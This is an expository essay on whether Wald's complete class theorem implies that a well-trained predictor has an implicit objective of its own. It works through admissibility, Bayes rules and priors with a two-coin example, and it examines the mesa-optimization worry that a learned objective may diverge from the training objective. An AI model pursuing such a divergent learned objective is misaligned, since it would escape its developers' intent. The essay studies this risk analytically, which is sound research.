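# Does Good Inference Imply That a Model Has an Implicit Objective?

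## The question and the terms it needs

Statistical decision theory treats an inference as an action that incurs a loss when it is wrong. In the 1940s the mathematician Abraham Wald proved a group of results in this field now called complete class theorems. Roughly, and under conditions that turn out to matter, for a given measure of loss, any method of turning data into actions that no other method uniformly beats is the best possible method for someone with some particular starting beliefs.

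Some people who study brains and AI systems further conclude that a neural network that has learned to infer well must be optimal for something. It then seems that the network must be optimizing something, and so has an objective of its own, perhaps one that nobody chose. If that reasoning holds, the claim that trained networks have their own objectives, which usually rests on guesses about what training produces, would follow from a theorem.

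### A coin with two possible biases

Someone picks one of two coins that look alike. One lands heads with probability 1/4, the other with probability 3/4. A predictor is a trained model that maps data to a probability or an estimate. Here, it takes the result of one flip of the chosen coin and outputs the probability that the next flip lands heads.

The coin's identity is unknown, and decision theorists call each possibility a *state* of the world. Here the state is $\theta$, the coin's chance of heads, which is either 1/4 or 3/4. The actions are reports, which are numbers $a$ between 0 and 1. A *decision rule* is a function from observations to actions, and here it consists of two numbers, the report after heads and the report after tails. A predictor is a decision rule whose actions are its reports.

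A *loss function* gives a number for how bad an action is in a given state. Take squared error, the squared gap between the report and what happens (1 for heads, 0 for tails). Even someone who knew the coin could not know the next flip, so the loss averages over it:

$$L(\theta,a)=\theta(1-a)^2+(1-\theta)a^2.$$

A *prior* is a probability distribution over the states before any data are observed. Suppose the prior gives the two coins equal probability. After one head, the heads-heavy coin has probability 3/4 by Bayes' theorem, and the chance that the next flip is heads is $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac34+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac58$. After one tail, that chance is 3/8.

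How well the rule "5/8 after heads, 3/8 after tails" does depends on the coin. The standard measure is the rule's *risk*, which is its expected loss in one fixed state, here one fixed coin. If the coin is the heads-heavy one, the first flip is heads with probability 3/4, and the report of 5/8 then has an expected loss of 13/64. The flip is tails with probability 1/4, and the report of 3/8 then has an expected loss of 21/64. The risk is $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac{13}{64}+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac{21}{64}=\tfrac{15}{64}$, and by symmetry it is the same for the other coin. Here is how the rule compares with three others.

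| Rule | Report after heads | Report after tails | Risk if $\theta=1/4$ | Risk if $\theta=3/4$ | Average, coins equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update from an even prior | 5/8 | 3/8 | 15/64 | 15/64 | 15/64 |
| Ignore the flip | 1/2 | 1/2 | 16/64 | 16/64 | 16/64 |
| Jump to the likelier coin | 3/4 | 1/4 | 16/64 | 16/64 | 16/64 |
| Always say 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 28/64 | 12/64 | 20/64 |

A rule is *admissible* when no other rule has risk at least as low in every state and lower in one. Ignoring the flip is inadmissible, because updating does better whichever coin it is. Jumping to the likelier coin is also inadmissible, and it falls short of updating by exactly the same margin even though it uses the data. The updating rule is admissible. So is the rule that always says 3/4, which does very badly if the coin is tails-heavy but which no other rule matches if the coin is heads-heavy.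 Admissibility is therefore a weak requirement, since a rule can meet it while ignoring the data and doing very badly in one state.

The last column of the table averages the risks over a prior. A *Bayes rule* is a decision rule that minimizes this average. Shaw (2019), in *Statistical Inference Lecture Four*, speaks of a Bayes rule "against" a prior, which is helpful because the rule depends on the prior. For example, someone who begins three-quarters sure of the heads-heavy coin should report 7/10 after heads and 1/2 after tails. A Bayes rule is easy to confuse with Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising probabilities, so abramdemski (2018) says "bayes-optimal" instead in *Complete Class*, an essay on the complete class theorems for readers interested in AI.

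### Objectives in training and objectives in the model

Now suppose engineers train a small neural network on many pairs of flips, half of the pairs from each coin, and adjust its parameters to lower the squared error of its report on the second flip. The loss that a training process minimizes is its *base objective*, which here is the average squared error over the training pairs.

The remaining vocabulary comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They count a system as an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies or similar things for those that "score high according to some objective function that is explicitly represented within the ...". The system must run a search and contain something that does the scoring, so good results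 are not enough. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no search. The optimizer is the person who looked through possible designs and chose this one. Hubinger and colleagues treat ordinary image classifiers the same way, because training optimizes them for low error but they do not in general optimize anything themselves.

A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained model that meets the definition, and its *mesa-objective* is the objective it searches with. ("Mesa" is meant as the counterpart of "meta", one level below the training process instead of one above.) Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever scoring criterion training happened to find that did well on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate how the two can differ with an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn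 identical scores throughout training. If the agent is then placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the two objectives lead to different routes.

The worry also applies to systems that only predict. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes mesa-optimization as possible whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including for next-word prediction, and adds that nothing guarantees that the model's objective will match the training loss.

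### The argument in five steps

With these terms the inference from good prediction to a hidden objective can be laid out in order.

1. Training on enough varied data yields a predictor that infers well.
2. A predictor that infers well is admissible.
3. Every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior, given a loss function.
4. A Bayes rule minimizes expected loss.
5. So the predictor has an objective, and that objective may not be the one it was trained on.

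Versions of this argument appear in neuroscience and in discussions of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In neuroscience, *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* (Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston, 2022) uses the complete class theorem to view any neural network that minimizes a cost function as performing Bayesian inference. In alignment, Arbital's *Coherence theorems* cites Wald's result for the view that any strategy without a better alternative amounts to a prior plus Bayesian updating. *There are no coherence theorems* criticizes a related argument, which concludes that advanced AI will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

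Both a derivation and experiments support Step 1. Two heads in a row make up 5/16 of the training pairs and heads-then-tails makes up 3/16, so 5/8 of the pairs that begin with heads continue with heads. If a fraction $q$ of the second flips are heads, a report of $a$ has average squared error $(a-q)^2+q(1-q)$, which is lowest at $a=q$. Training therefore pushes the report after heads towards 5/8, the same number that Bayes' theorem gave, although the network is never told which coin produced which pair. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) give the general version for log loss, the usual penalty in language modelling, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what actually happened. Each training step samples a task, samples a sequence from that task, and trains the model on the sequence. A model that is flexible enough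 and fully trained then predicts approximately like a Bayesian who averages over the tasks, weighting each by its probability given the data so far. They credit the result to earlier work by Ortega and others.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, ran an experiment close to the coin example. They trained a two-layer transformer (a small relative of the networks behind current language models) on sequences of flips from coins with heads probability 0.2 or 0.8, equally often, and a second one on coins with any bias between 0 and 1. Both networks tracked the predictions of a Bayesian who knows the relevant prior, at every bias and sequence length tested. On coins of bias 0.2 or 0.8, the network trained on just those two biases had a total loss over 256 predictions 2.293 bits lower than the other network's. For two ideal Bayesians with the corresponding priors, the difference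 on the same sequences was 2.290 bits. This close match is stronger evidence than the tracking alone that networks this small, on a problem this simple, learn to predict as well as the prior allows.

The middle steps use the theorem. *On Experiments* (2025) states it in its strongest form, that a rule is admissible if and only if some prior makes it Bayes, and concludes that choosing an admissible algorithm is equivalent to choosing a prior. That form holds the loss function fixed. An outsider examining a finished predictor may know neither the prior nor the loss function, and *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?*, a neuroscience paper, accordingly refers to at least one *pair* of prior beliefs and cost function for which the behaviour is optimal. A prior–loss pair is a prior and a loss function under which a given rule is a Bayes rule. The second half of step 5 depends on the fact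 that a pair that fits the predictor's reports need not contain the loss function that the engineers used.

### What "has an objective" can mean

People say that a system "has an objective" in at least three senses, and the conclusion in step 5 changes a good deal depending on which sense we use.

An *as-if objective* is a loss that the model's behaviour happens to minimize, whatever goes on inside it. A scrap of paper with "heads: 5/8, tails: 3/8" written on it has one, namely squared error averaged over an even prior. Economists are familiar with this sense. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes to apply it to AI models through representation theorems, which guarantee that if a model's behaviour satisfies certain axioms, then some well-defined objective rationalizes it. Such attributions can be useful for prediction, but they can also be very easy to make. Hubinger and colleagues, who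 call the objective one would infer from behaviour the "behavioral objective", point out that even a brick arguably has one, which scores 1 for whatever the brick does and 0 for anything else. In the comments under abramdemski's essay, the user jessicata makes a similar point about bargaining. A fair division of goods may maximize some weighted sum of everyone's interests even though the people who reached it never computed that sum. She writes that the sum rationalizes the outcome but isn't how it came about, and abramdemski basically agreed.

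A *represented objective* is a working part of the model's computation. For example, a program might take the observed flip, try candidate reports from 0 to 1 in small steps, calculate the expected squared error of each, and print the report with the lowest. Its output matches the scrap of paper, but the program contains a formula for squared error, and replacing that formula with a different one would change the reports. The 2019 definition of an optimizer requires an objective in this sense.

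Behaviour is weak evidence that a model represents a loss. Feder and Urbanke matched their transformers to the ideal Bayesian within hundredths of a bit on much harder sources than coins, but they still caution that "agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation", and representing a loss is a further claim still. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, give two reasons for looking beyond behaviour to identify an agent's goals. An agent may fail at a goal because it lacks the ability, and an agent with the wrong goal may behave well because good behaviour serves that goal for now. They had a language model steer through a grid towards a goal square and compared its moves with the best possible ones. They also trained probes, small classifiers that read information off a network's internal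 activity, and recovered a rough map of the grid, with approximate cues to the positions of the agent and the goal, and some of the agent's upcoming moves. These results are evidence about what the network encodes, but it is harder to show that anything in it scores options.

An *outcome-directed objective*, such as "make the next flip come up heads", is about how the world turns out rather than how accurate a report is. In the coin example, no behaviour could reveal such an objective, because the report has no effect on the coin and so every report serves the objective equally well. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) makes the same point with a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese, where wandering at random looks no different from seeking cheese. If a person instead used the report to decide which coin to flip next, the two kinds of objective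 would lead to different reports. A predictor that scored its reports for accuracy would aim at the true chance of heads, while one that scored them by whether heads came up would give whatever report led the person to choose the coin biased towards heads.

Fears about mesa-optimizers mostly concern objectives that are both represented and outcome-directed. Hubinger and colleagues are particularly concerned about objective functions and optimization procedures "that generalize to the real world."

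Each step in the argument needs a separate check. Mathematics can settle whether a given predictor is admissible and whether the theorem covers it. If the theorem does cover it, someone who has only the reports can try to infer a prior and a loss from them, count the other prior and loss pairs that would have produced the same reports, and look for experiments that distinguish those pairs. A represented objective can be found only by examining the network's internals, and any objective found there might concern only the accuracy of the next report.

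## Checking admissibility, and what the complete class theorem gives

Step 2 of the argument is that a predictor that infers well is admissible, and step 3 is that an admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior. Checking either step first requires specifying the possible states and the loss from each action in each state. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, treats both as primitives that the decision maker supplies before any analysis.

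Wald published his first paper on statistical decisions in 1939 and set out the mature theory in a 1950 book. He proved complete class theorems under several sets of conditions. When there are finitely many states, the theorem requires very few conditions and the proof is short.

### The theorem for finitely many states

If there are finitely many states, someone has chosen a loss function, and rules may be randomized, then every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for at least one prior. The proof below follows abramdemski's sketch and fills in the missing steps.

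Each rule has a list of risks, one for each state. With two coins the list has two numbers, so each rule is a point in the plane. Its horizontal position is its risk if the coin is tails-heavy, and its vertical position is its risk if the coin is heads-heavy. Lower and further left is better. The points of all the available rules make up the *risk set*.

This set is *convex*, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, because rules may use chance. If someone follows rule A with probability $\lambda$ and rule B otherwise, the risk in every state is $\lambda$ times A's risk plus $1-\lambda$ times B's. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the point of the mixed rule moves along the straight line from B to A. The course notes *Decision Theory and Bayesian Methods* illustrate this with a commuter. Driving has a loss of 3 in rain and 5 in sun, and public transit has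 a loss of 5 in rain and 2 in sun. A commuter who drives with probability 3/5 and otherwise takes transit has an expected loss of 3.8 in either weather, while each pure choice has a worst-case loss of 5.

Now take an admissible rule with risks $s=(s_1,\dots,s_k)$, and consider the set of points that are lower than $s$ in every coordinate. In the plane, this set is the unbounded quadrant below and to the left of $s$. The set is convex too, and no available rule has its point there, because that rule would have lower risk than the admissible rule in every state.

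So there are two convex sets that do not overlap. By a standard result, the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat boundary fits between them (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a "hyperplane" in general). In symbols, there are numbers $p_1,\dots,p_k$, not all zero, such that

$$p_1y_1+\dots+p_ky_k\;\le\;p_1x_1+\dots+p_kx_k$$

for every point $y$ in the quadrant and every point $x$ in the risk set. The list $p$ is the boundary's *normal vector*, the direction at right angles to it.

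None of these numbers can be negative. If $p_1$ were negative, we could pick a point of the quadrant with $y_1$ far enough below zero that the left side exceeded the right. We can therefore divide the numbers by their sum to get a prior, with one non-negative number for each state, adding up to 1. The quadrant contains points as close to $s$ as we like, so the inequality still holds with $s$ in place of $y$. The left side is then the admissible rule's risk averaged over the prior $p$, and the right side is the same average for any other rule. No other rule has a lower average, so the admissible rule is a Bayes rule for $p$.

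This proof assumes a loss function from the start, because calculating risk requires one, and derives only the prior. An argument that uses the theorem to discover what a predictor is minimizing has therefore already assumed the loss function, which is the most interesting part of its conclusion.

Calling the prior a belief is also a stretch. The numbers $p_i$ are rates of exchange between risk in one state and risk in another. abramdemski uses the same proof with people in place of states and each person's losses in place of risks, and gets weights for the members of a group, which no one would read as probabilities that the group assigns to its members.

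The theorem depends on including randomized rules in the comparison. In an example from the same essay, one action is worth 2 in each of two worlds, a second is worth 1 and 10, and a third is worth 10 and 1. Neither alternative dominates the first action, yet no prior makes it best. A fair coin toss between the other two does dominate it, with an expected worth of 5.5 in both worlds. So if the comparison leaves out randomized rules, an undominated rule need not be Bayes. This could matter for trained networks, many of which always give the same output for the same input, but it does not matter under squared error. A lemma in Duanmu and Roy (2016), *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, covers all convex losses, for which reporting the average of several possible reports is at least as good as picking one of them at random.

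The converse of the theorem, that every Bayes rule is admissible, holds if the prior gives every state positive probability, since a rule that dominated a Bayes rule would have a lower average loss. It can fail if the prior rules out a state. Suppose that the coin is either tails-heavy or double-headed, and that someone is certain it is double-headed. Reporting 1 after heads and 0.9 after tails is a Bayes rule for this person, who gives tails no chance of happening and so expects no loss from a bad report there. But reporting 0.25 after tails does better if the coin is tails-heavy and equally well if it is double-headed. The theorem as abramdemski states it, with "if and only if", is therefore slightly too strong.

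### The prior behind the coin reports

It is convenient to measure the loss against the coin's true chance of heads, $L(\theta,a)=(a-\theta)^2$. The earlier loss, measured against the next flip, is larger by $\theta(1-\theta)$. This difference is 3/16 for both coins whatever the report, so every comparison between rules stays the same.

The rule that picks the more likely coin reports 0.25 after tails and 0.75 after heads. If the coin is tails-heavy, the flip is tails with probability 3/4, and the report is right. The flip is heads with probability 1/4, and the report is then off by 0.5, for a loss of 0.25. The risk is therefore $\tfrac14\times0.25=0.0625$, and by symmetry it is the same for the heads-heavy coin.

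Now suppose the reports are 0.375 and 0.625. If the coin is tails-heavy, the risk is

$$\tfrac34(0.125)^2+\tfrac14(0.375)^2\approx0.0469,$$

and again it is the same for the other coin. The second rule dominates the first, although the first is exactly right three times out of four and the second never is. Squared error penalizes the occasional large miss heavily enough to reverse the order.

In the plane of risks, the better rule is the point (0.0469, 0.0469). The line through this point that separates the risk set from the quadrant of points with lower risk in both states slopes down at 45 degrees. Its normal vector therefore has equal components, so the prior gives the two states equal probability.

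Someone who sees only the two reports can calculate the prior without drawing anything. Under squared error, the best report is the average of the two possible chances of heads, weighted by their probabilities after the flip. If $w$ is the probability of the heads-heavy coin after the flip, the best report is $a=\tfrac14+\tfrac12w$, so $w=2a-\tfrac12$. Heads triples the odds of the heads-heavy coin and tails divides them by three, so reversing that change gives the odds before the flip. A report of 0.625 after heads means $w=0.75$, or odds of 3 to 1, so the odds before the flip were even. A report of 0.375 after tails means $w=0.25$, or odds of 1 to 3, which also gives even odds before the flip.

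Each report on its own implies a prior, and a rule is Bayes only if the two priors agree.

| Rule | Report after tails | Report after heads | Prior for heads-heavy coin, from tails report | Prior for heads-heavy coin, from heads report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update from an even prior | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Update from a 3/4 prior | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Always say 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
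| Jump to the likelier coin | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| Ignore the flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

Only the two inadmissible rules fail the test. Jumping to the likelier coin would require having been certain of the tails-heavy coin before seeing tails, and of the heads-heavy coin before seeing heads.

All of this assumes squared error. If the loss were the absolute difference between the report and the true chance, reporting the likelier coin's chance would be the Bayes rule for an even prior.

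It also assumed that there are only two possible coins. Skibinsky and Rukhin (1989), in *Admissible Estimators of Binomial Probability and the Inverse Bayes Rule Map*, studied the same problem, also under squared error, for a coin that may have any chance of heads between 0 and 1. They derived formulas that recover features of the prior from the reports. For a single flip, any pair of reports strictly between 0 and 1 is Bayes for some prior, as long as the report after heads is at least as high as the report after tails. For example, 0.25 after tails and 0.75 after heads are the right reports for someone who thinks the coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be about 0.146 or about 0.854. So the same predictor, judged by the same loss, is inadmissible if the only possible coins are 1/4 and 3/4, but admissible if any coin is possible.

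With more data, more rules fail. Suppose that a predictor sees three flips and reports 1/4, 1/3, 2/3 or 3/4 when the number of heads is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Skibinsky and Rukhin show that no prior on the coin's bias produces these reports and that the rule is inadmissible, even though it looks reasonable, since the reports rise with the number of heads and treat heads and tails alike. The jump from 1/3 to 2/3 only makes sense for someone who expects a strongly biased coin, and that person should give more extreme reports when all three flips match. By their formula, those reports would have to be at most 2/9 for no heads and at least 7/9 for three. Finding this out took a calculation even for a rule with four numbers. A language model has vastly more possible inputs, and nobody has a comparable list of its reports.

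### Admissible rules that infer nothing

Always saying 0.75 passes the test in the table, although the rule ignores the flip. The AI researcher Abram Demski corrected his essay after a discussion of a similar rule. He had first stated the theorem for "non-dogmatic" priors, which give every state a probability above zero. Jessica Taylor, who comments as jessicata, objected with the example of a coin about to be flipped and a squared-error penalty on the predicted chance of heads. Always predicting 0 is admissible, because no other prediction does as well if the coin comes up tails. But anyone who gives heads any chance should predict more than 0, so no non-dogmatic prior leads to this rule.

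Demski agreed. He had treated the separating hyperplane's inequality as strict, but it allows ties, and so allows a prior of exactly zero. He changed the theorem to "some prior" and guessed that his first version might still hold with finitely many actions. It does hold if the states and observations are also finite, because the risk set then has flat sides and corners, and a line touching it at an admissible point can always tilt until both of its weights are positive. For example, if reports had to be whole hundredths, someone 99.9% sure of the heads-heavy coin would report 0.75 after either flip. With a continuum of reports, the edge of the risk set is curved, and only a horizontal or vertical line touches it at its end, so one weight must be zero.

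(In the two-coin example, always saying 0 is inadmissible, because always saying 0.25 is closer to the truth for either coin. Taylor's rule needs a state in which heads never comes up.)

Constant outputs like these can be admissible, so we can't reverse step 2 and conclude that an admissible predictor infers well. Manski makes this point about Wald's framework as a whole. In that framework, a decision rule is any function from data to actions. It "need not perform inference", and none of the usual criteria for choosing among rules refers to inference.

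The prior also doesn't show how anyone chose the rule. Reporting 0.375 and 0.625 minimizes both the average risk under an even prior and the worst-case risk. An engineer who had no opinion about the coin and cared only about the worst case would choose the same two numbers.

### Infinitely many states

Many quantities that a predictor might estimate are continuous. Suppose the state $\theta$ can be any real number, and the data consist of one measurement $X$, which equals $\theta$ plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. Under squared error, the obvious rule of reporting $X$ is admissible and has a risk of 1 for every $\theta$.

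Yet it is not a Bayes rule for any prior. Someone whose prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $v$ should report $\tfrac{v}{v+1}X$, which pulls the measurement towards 0. With a variance of 99 the factor is 0.99, and no finite variance makes it 1. No prior of another shape gives this rule either. Wald's theorems for infinite state spaces avoid such cases by requiring the states to form a compact set (roughly, one that is bounded and includes its edges) and the risks to vary continuously in a strong sense. Duanmu and Roy point out that even this textbook problem does not meet his conditions.

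Statisticians have repaired the theorem by widening the class of rules it includes. The rule "report $X$" is the limit of the Bayes rules above as the variance grows. Mechanically applying Bayes' theorem with a prior that spreads weight evenly over the entire number line also gives this rule. Statisticians call such a prior *improper* because its total weight is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution. Under various conditions on the noise and the loss, every admissible rule is a limit of Bayes rules or is Bayes for a possibly improper prior.

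But the wider classes also include rules that are inadmissible. The most famous example is due to Charles Stein. Take ten unrelated quantities, and for each one a sample mean that has normally distributed error with variance 1. Let the loss be the total squared error. The obvious rule is to report the ten sample means. They are limits of Bayes rules, exactly as in the case of one quantity, and their risk is 10 whatever the true values are. In 1961, James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit rule that does better everywhere. For ten quantities it multiplies all the sample means by the same factor,

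$$1-\frac{8}{x_1^2+\dots+x_{10}^2},$$

and its risk is

$$10-64\,E\!\left[\frac{1}{8+2K}\right],$$

where $E$ stands for the average and $K$ is a random count that follows a Poisson distribution, whose mean is half the sum of the squared true values. If all the true values are 0, then $K$ is always 0 and the risk is $10-8=2$. If they are all 1, the risk is about 6.2. It climbs towards 10 as the true values move away from 0, but never gets there. The reason that shrinking helps is that noise spreads the sample means out. On average the sum of their squares is too large by 10.

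The improvement requires at least three quantities, since the sample means are admissible with one or two. When James and Stein presented their results, several people worried that the improvement depended on using a loss that can grow without limit. James and Stein showed that a similar rule also improves on the sample means under many losses that grow more slowly, and that the noise does not have to be normal. Their own rule is also inadmissible, though they thought it unlikely that anyone would improve on it much.

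This example counts against step 2. Least-squares estimates like these go back to Gauss, and no unbiased rule has lower risk. Statisticians relied on them for well over a century, and few would have said that this was bad inference. Wald himself went wrong on a similar problem in a 1939 paper, where he tried to show that the standard estimator of a single unknown quantity of this general kind is admissible. James and Stein found the proof unconvincing, because he had swapped the order of two integrals without comment, and the analogous claim for several quantities is false.

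Something similar happens to predictors that output probabilities. *Admissible Predictive Density Estimation* (Brown, George and Xu, 2008) considers forecasts of a second set of noisy measurements, given a first set of measurements of the same quantities. The loss is how much worse the forecast does under log loss than the true distribution would. Every admissible forecast is Bayes for a prior that may be improper, so a complete class theorem does hold. But the forecast from the flat prior, the natural default, is inadmissible when there are three or more quantities.

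When predicting long sequences, there may be no admissible predictors. Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, supposes that an unknown source from a known collection produces a sequence of symbols. A predictor's loss on a source is its long-run average excess log loss compared with the source's true probabilities. Ryabko proves that for any predictor there is a Bayesian mixture of sources that does at least as well on every source in the collection. This is a strong complete class theorem that needs no conditions on the collection.

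But no predictor is admissible unless some predictor can bring the loss to zero on every source. If a predictor has some loss on a source, we can average its probabilities with the source's probabilities. The averaged predictor's total loss is at most one bit higher than the original's, a difference that vanishes in a long-run average, and its loss on the chosen source is zero. The averaged predictor can then be improved in the same way with another source.

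Ryabko also describes a result about sources outside the collection. For some collections, every Bayesian mixture falls short of the best member by a fixed margin on some outside source, while a predictor that is not a mixture keeps up with the best member on every source. This is a real concern for a claim about language models, because internet text doesn't come from any collection that anyone has written down.

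#### Priors with infinitesimal weights

Duanmu and Roy restored the link between admissible and Bayes rules with no conditions on the states or the loss beyond finite risk. They use a number system that includes *infinitesimals*, which are positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number, and numbers larger than every ordinary one. In this system, a prior can have infinite variance and still be a probability distribution. In the problem with a single measurement, the average risk of reporting $X$ exceeds the lowest possible average by $\tfrac{1}{v+1}$, which is infinitesimal when $v$ is infinite.

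The theorem concerns *extended admissible* rules. A rule is extended admissible if no other rule beats it by at least some fixed margin, however small, in every state. This holds exactly when the rule's average risk under some prior in the larger system is within an infinitesimal of the minimum. Stein's example shows that extended admissibility is weaker than admissibility. Estimating ten means by their sample means is extended admissible, because the advantage of the James–Stein rule shrinks to nothing as the true values grow.

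*Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, a later paper by Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), closes the gap. It proves that a rule is admissible exactly when it has the lowest average risk among ordinary rules for some prior that gives every ordinary state at least an infinitesimal weight. The set of rules must be convex, which it is if rules may use chance. The theorem covers even rules like always saying 0.75. If the prior gives the tails-heavy coin an infinitesimal weight, this rule's average risk is infinitesimal, because it has no risk on the heads-heavy coin. Any ordinary rule with different reports has an ordinary positive risk on the heads-heavy coin, so its average risk is larger.

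So "admissible" and "Bayes" do coincide in one sense. But this is little help to someone who wants to learn about a predictor from its behaviour, because the general proof shows that a suitable prior exists without giving a way to calculate it, and no experiment could distinguish an infinitesimal weight from zero.

*On Experiments* argues that computer scientists can restrict themselves to finite sets, because a digital computer has finitely many states and anything of interest either is finite or has a good enough finite approximation. This is a fair point about a network's inputs and outputs. But the states in the theorem are possible ways for the world to be, and someone has to choose how to approximate them, which affects which rules are admissible. Once we assume that $\theta$ lies between minus a million and a million, reporting $X$ is no longer admissible even for a single quantity,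 since a rule that replaces reports outside the range with the nearest end of it does better. Bounding the states makes the theorem true partly by making some previously admissible rules inadmissible.

### Networks that are only nearly optimal

Real training stops short of the minimum. Suppose a network in the coin example reports 0.38 after tails and 0.62 after heads. The first report implies a prior of about 0.513 for the heads-heavy coin and the second a prior of about 0.487. No single prior produces both, so this is not a Bayes rule. Its risk is 0.0469 for either coin, which is 0.000025 higher than the updating rule's. It is therefore inadmissible, and strictly speaking the theorem does not apply to it. The same is probably true of every trained network of any size. Feder and Urbanke's transformers came within hundredths of a bit of the ideal Bayesian but did not match it exactly.

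An approximate version of the theorem still holds. Duanmu and Roy call a rule $\varepsilon$-admissible if no other rule has risk lower by at least $\varepsilon$ in every state, and $\varepsilon$-Bayes if, for some prior, its average risk is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. With finitely many states, every $\varepsilon$-admissible rule is $\varepsilon$-Bayes. The proof is the same as before, except that the quadrant is moved down and to the left by $\varepsilon$. The moved quadrant does not intersect the risk set, so the boundary between them still gives a prior, and the final inequality is off by at most $\varepsilon$.

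How useful this is depends on the size of $\varepsilon$. For an even prior, ignoring the flip and jumping to the likelier coin both have an average risk within 1/64 of the minimum. At that tolerance, both rules count as nearly Bayes for the same prior, even though one makes no use of the evidence and the other overreacts to it. At a tolerance of 0.000025, neither rule does.

Even a tiny $\varepsilon$ leaves some reports almost unconstrained. Under squared error, the gap in average risk equals the average squared distance between a rule's reports and the Bayes rule's reports, with each observation weighted by its probability under the prior. For the network above, the distance is 0.005 after either flip, so the gap is 0.000025. But if a predictor has many possible inputs and one of them has a probability of one in a million, a report on that input that differs from the Bayes rule's by 0.5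 adds only 0.00000025 to the gap. Near-admissibility therefore constrains a predictor tightly on common inputs but hardly at all on rare ones, and people worried about hidden objectives care most about the rare ones.

### At the minimum of the training loss

For a fully trained predictor, we can show much more directly that it is a Bayes rule, without using risk sets or hyperplanes. In the coin example, the engineers draw half of their training pairs from each coin, so a rule's expected training loss is half its risk on one coin plus half its risk on the other. This is its average risk under an even prior. A Bayes rule for that prior is defined as a rule that minimizes this average, so the network is a Bayes rule if it reaches the lowest expected loss that any rule can reach.

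Its reports also match those from Bayes' theorem, as the derivation for step 1 showed. Hoff (2013) proves a general version in *Bayes estimators*. A rule with the lowest average risk, if that risk is finite, also has the lowest expected loss given the data for almost every observation. If it did worse on a set of observations with positive probability, replacing its reports there would lower the average risk.

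Manski notes that the equivalence requires an unconstrained choice of rules. A network too simple to respond to its input could at best report 0.5 every time. This rule minimises the training loss among the functions the network can compute, but it is inadmissible among all rules. The phrase "almost every" also excludes observations that never occur. If the network has a third possible input, for a coin that lands on its edge, and no training pair contains it, then every report on that input is equally optimal. Neither the training loss nor the theorem determines the network's behaviour on that input, so neither can show that the network has a further objective that would determine it.

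The complete class theorem is useful when we know only that no rule dominates a predictor, because it then supplies a prior that nobody had specified. For a predictor at the minimum of its training loss, the engineers have already specified both the prior, which is the mixture of coins in the training data, and the loss, which is squared error. Applying the theorem with that loss only recovers the base objective.

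## Recovering the prior and the loss, and counting the pairs that fit

An outsider who has only the coin predictor's two reports, 0.375 after tails and 0.625 after heads, has to work backwards and ask which prior–loss pairs would make these reports the best ones. A pair fits if no other rule has a lower average risk, which in symbols is

$$r(\delta)=\sum_\theta \pi(\theta)\sum_x P(x\mid\theta)\,L(\theta,\delta(x)).$$

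Here $\pi(\theta)$ is the prior probability of coin $\theta$, $P(x\mid\theta)$ is the chance that this coin gives flip $x$, and $\delta(x)$ is the report after that flip. Infinitely many pairs of prior and loss fit. Some differ only in their units, while others differ in almost everything one would want to know about a predictor.

### Rescaling, and constants for each state

Multiply the loss by a positive number $c$ and add any amount $k(\theta)$ that depends on the coin but not on the report:

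$$L'(\theta,a)=c\,L(\theta,a)+k(\theta).$$

The average risk becomes $c\,r(\delta)+\sum_\theta\pi(\theta)k(\theta)$. The last sum is the same for every rule, so the same rule is still best. Measuring the loss against the next flip instead of the coin's true chance of heads was a change of this kind, with $k(\theta)=\theta(1-\theta)$.

The added term leaves the best reports unchanged only for someone who averages over a prior. Suppose we add 1 to the loss whenever the coin is heads-heavy. The squared error never exceeds 9/16, so the heads-heavy coin is always the worse case, and an engineer who minimizes the worst-case loss should always report 0.75. Reports of 0.375 and 0.625 are still the Bayes rule for an even prior.

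### Trading the prior against the loss

Now give each coin its own positive weight $c(\theta)$, multiply the loss by it, and divide the prior by it:

$$L'(\theta,a)=c(\theta)\,L(\theta,a),\qquad \pi'(\theta)=\frac{\pi(\theta)/c(\theta)}{\sum_t \pi(t)/c(t)}.$$

The weights cancel in the average risk, apart from a factor that is the same for every rule. Only the product of prior and weight affects which rule is best.

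Suppose someone starts out three-quarters sure that the coin is the heads-heavy one, and an error is three times as bad for them if the coin is tails-heavy. After a head, their odds for the heads-heavy coin are 9 to 1. Tripling the weight of errors on the tails-heavy coin changes this to 9 to 3, or 3 to 1. Someone with an even prior also has odds of 3 to 1 after a head, so both people report 0.625. But the first person believes that the next flip will land heads with probability 0.7.

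Everyone in this table reports 0.625 after heads and 0.375 after tails.

| Prior for heads-heavy coin | Weight of errors if tails-heavy (1 if heads-heavy) | Own probability of heads after a head | Own probability of heads after a tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 3/4 | 3 | 0.700 | 0.500 |
| 9/10 | 9 | 0.732 | 0.625 |
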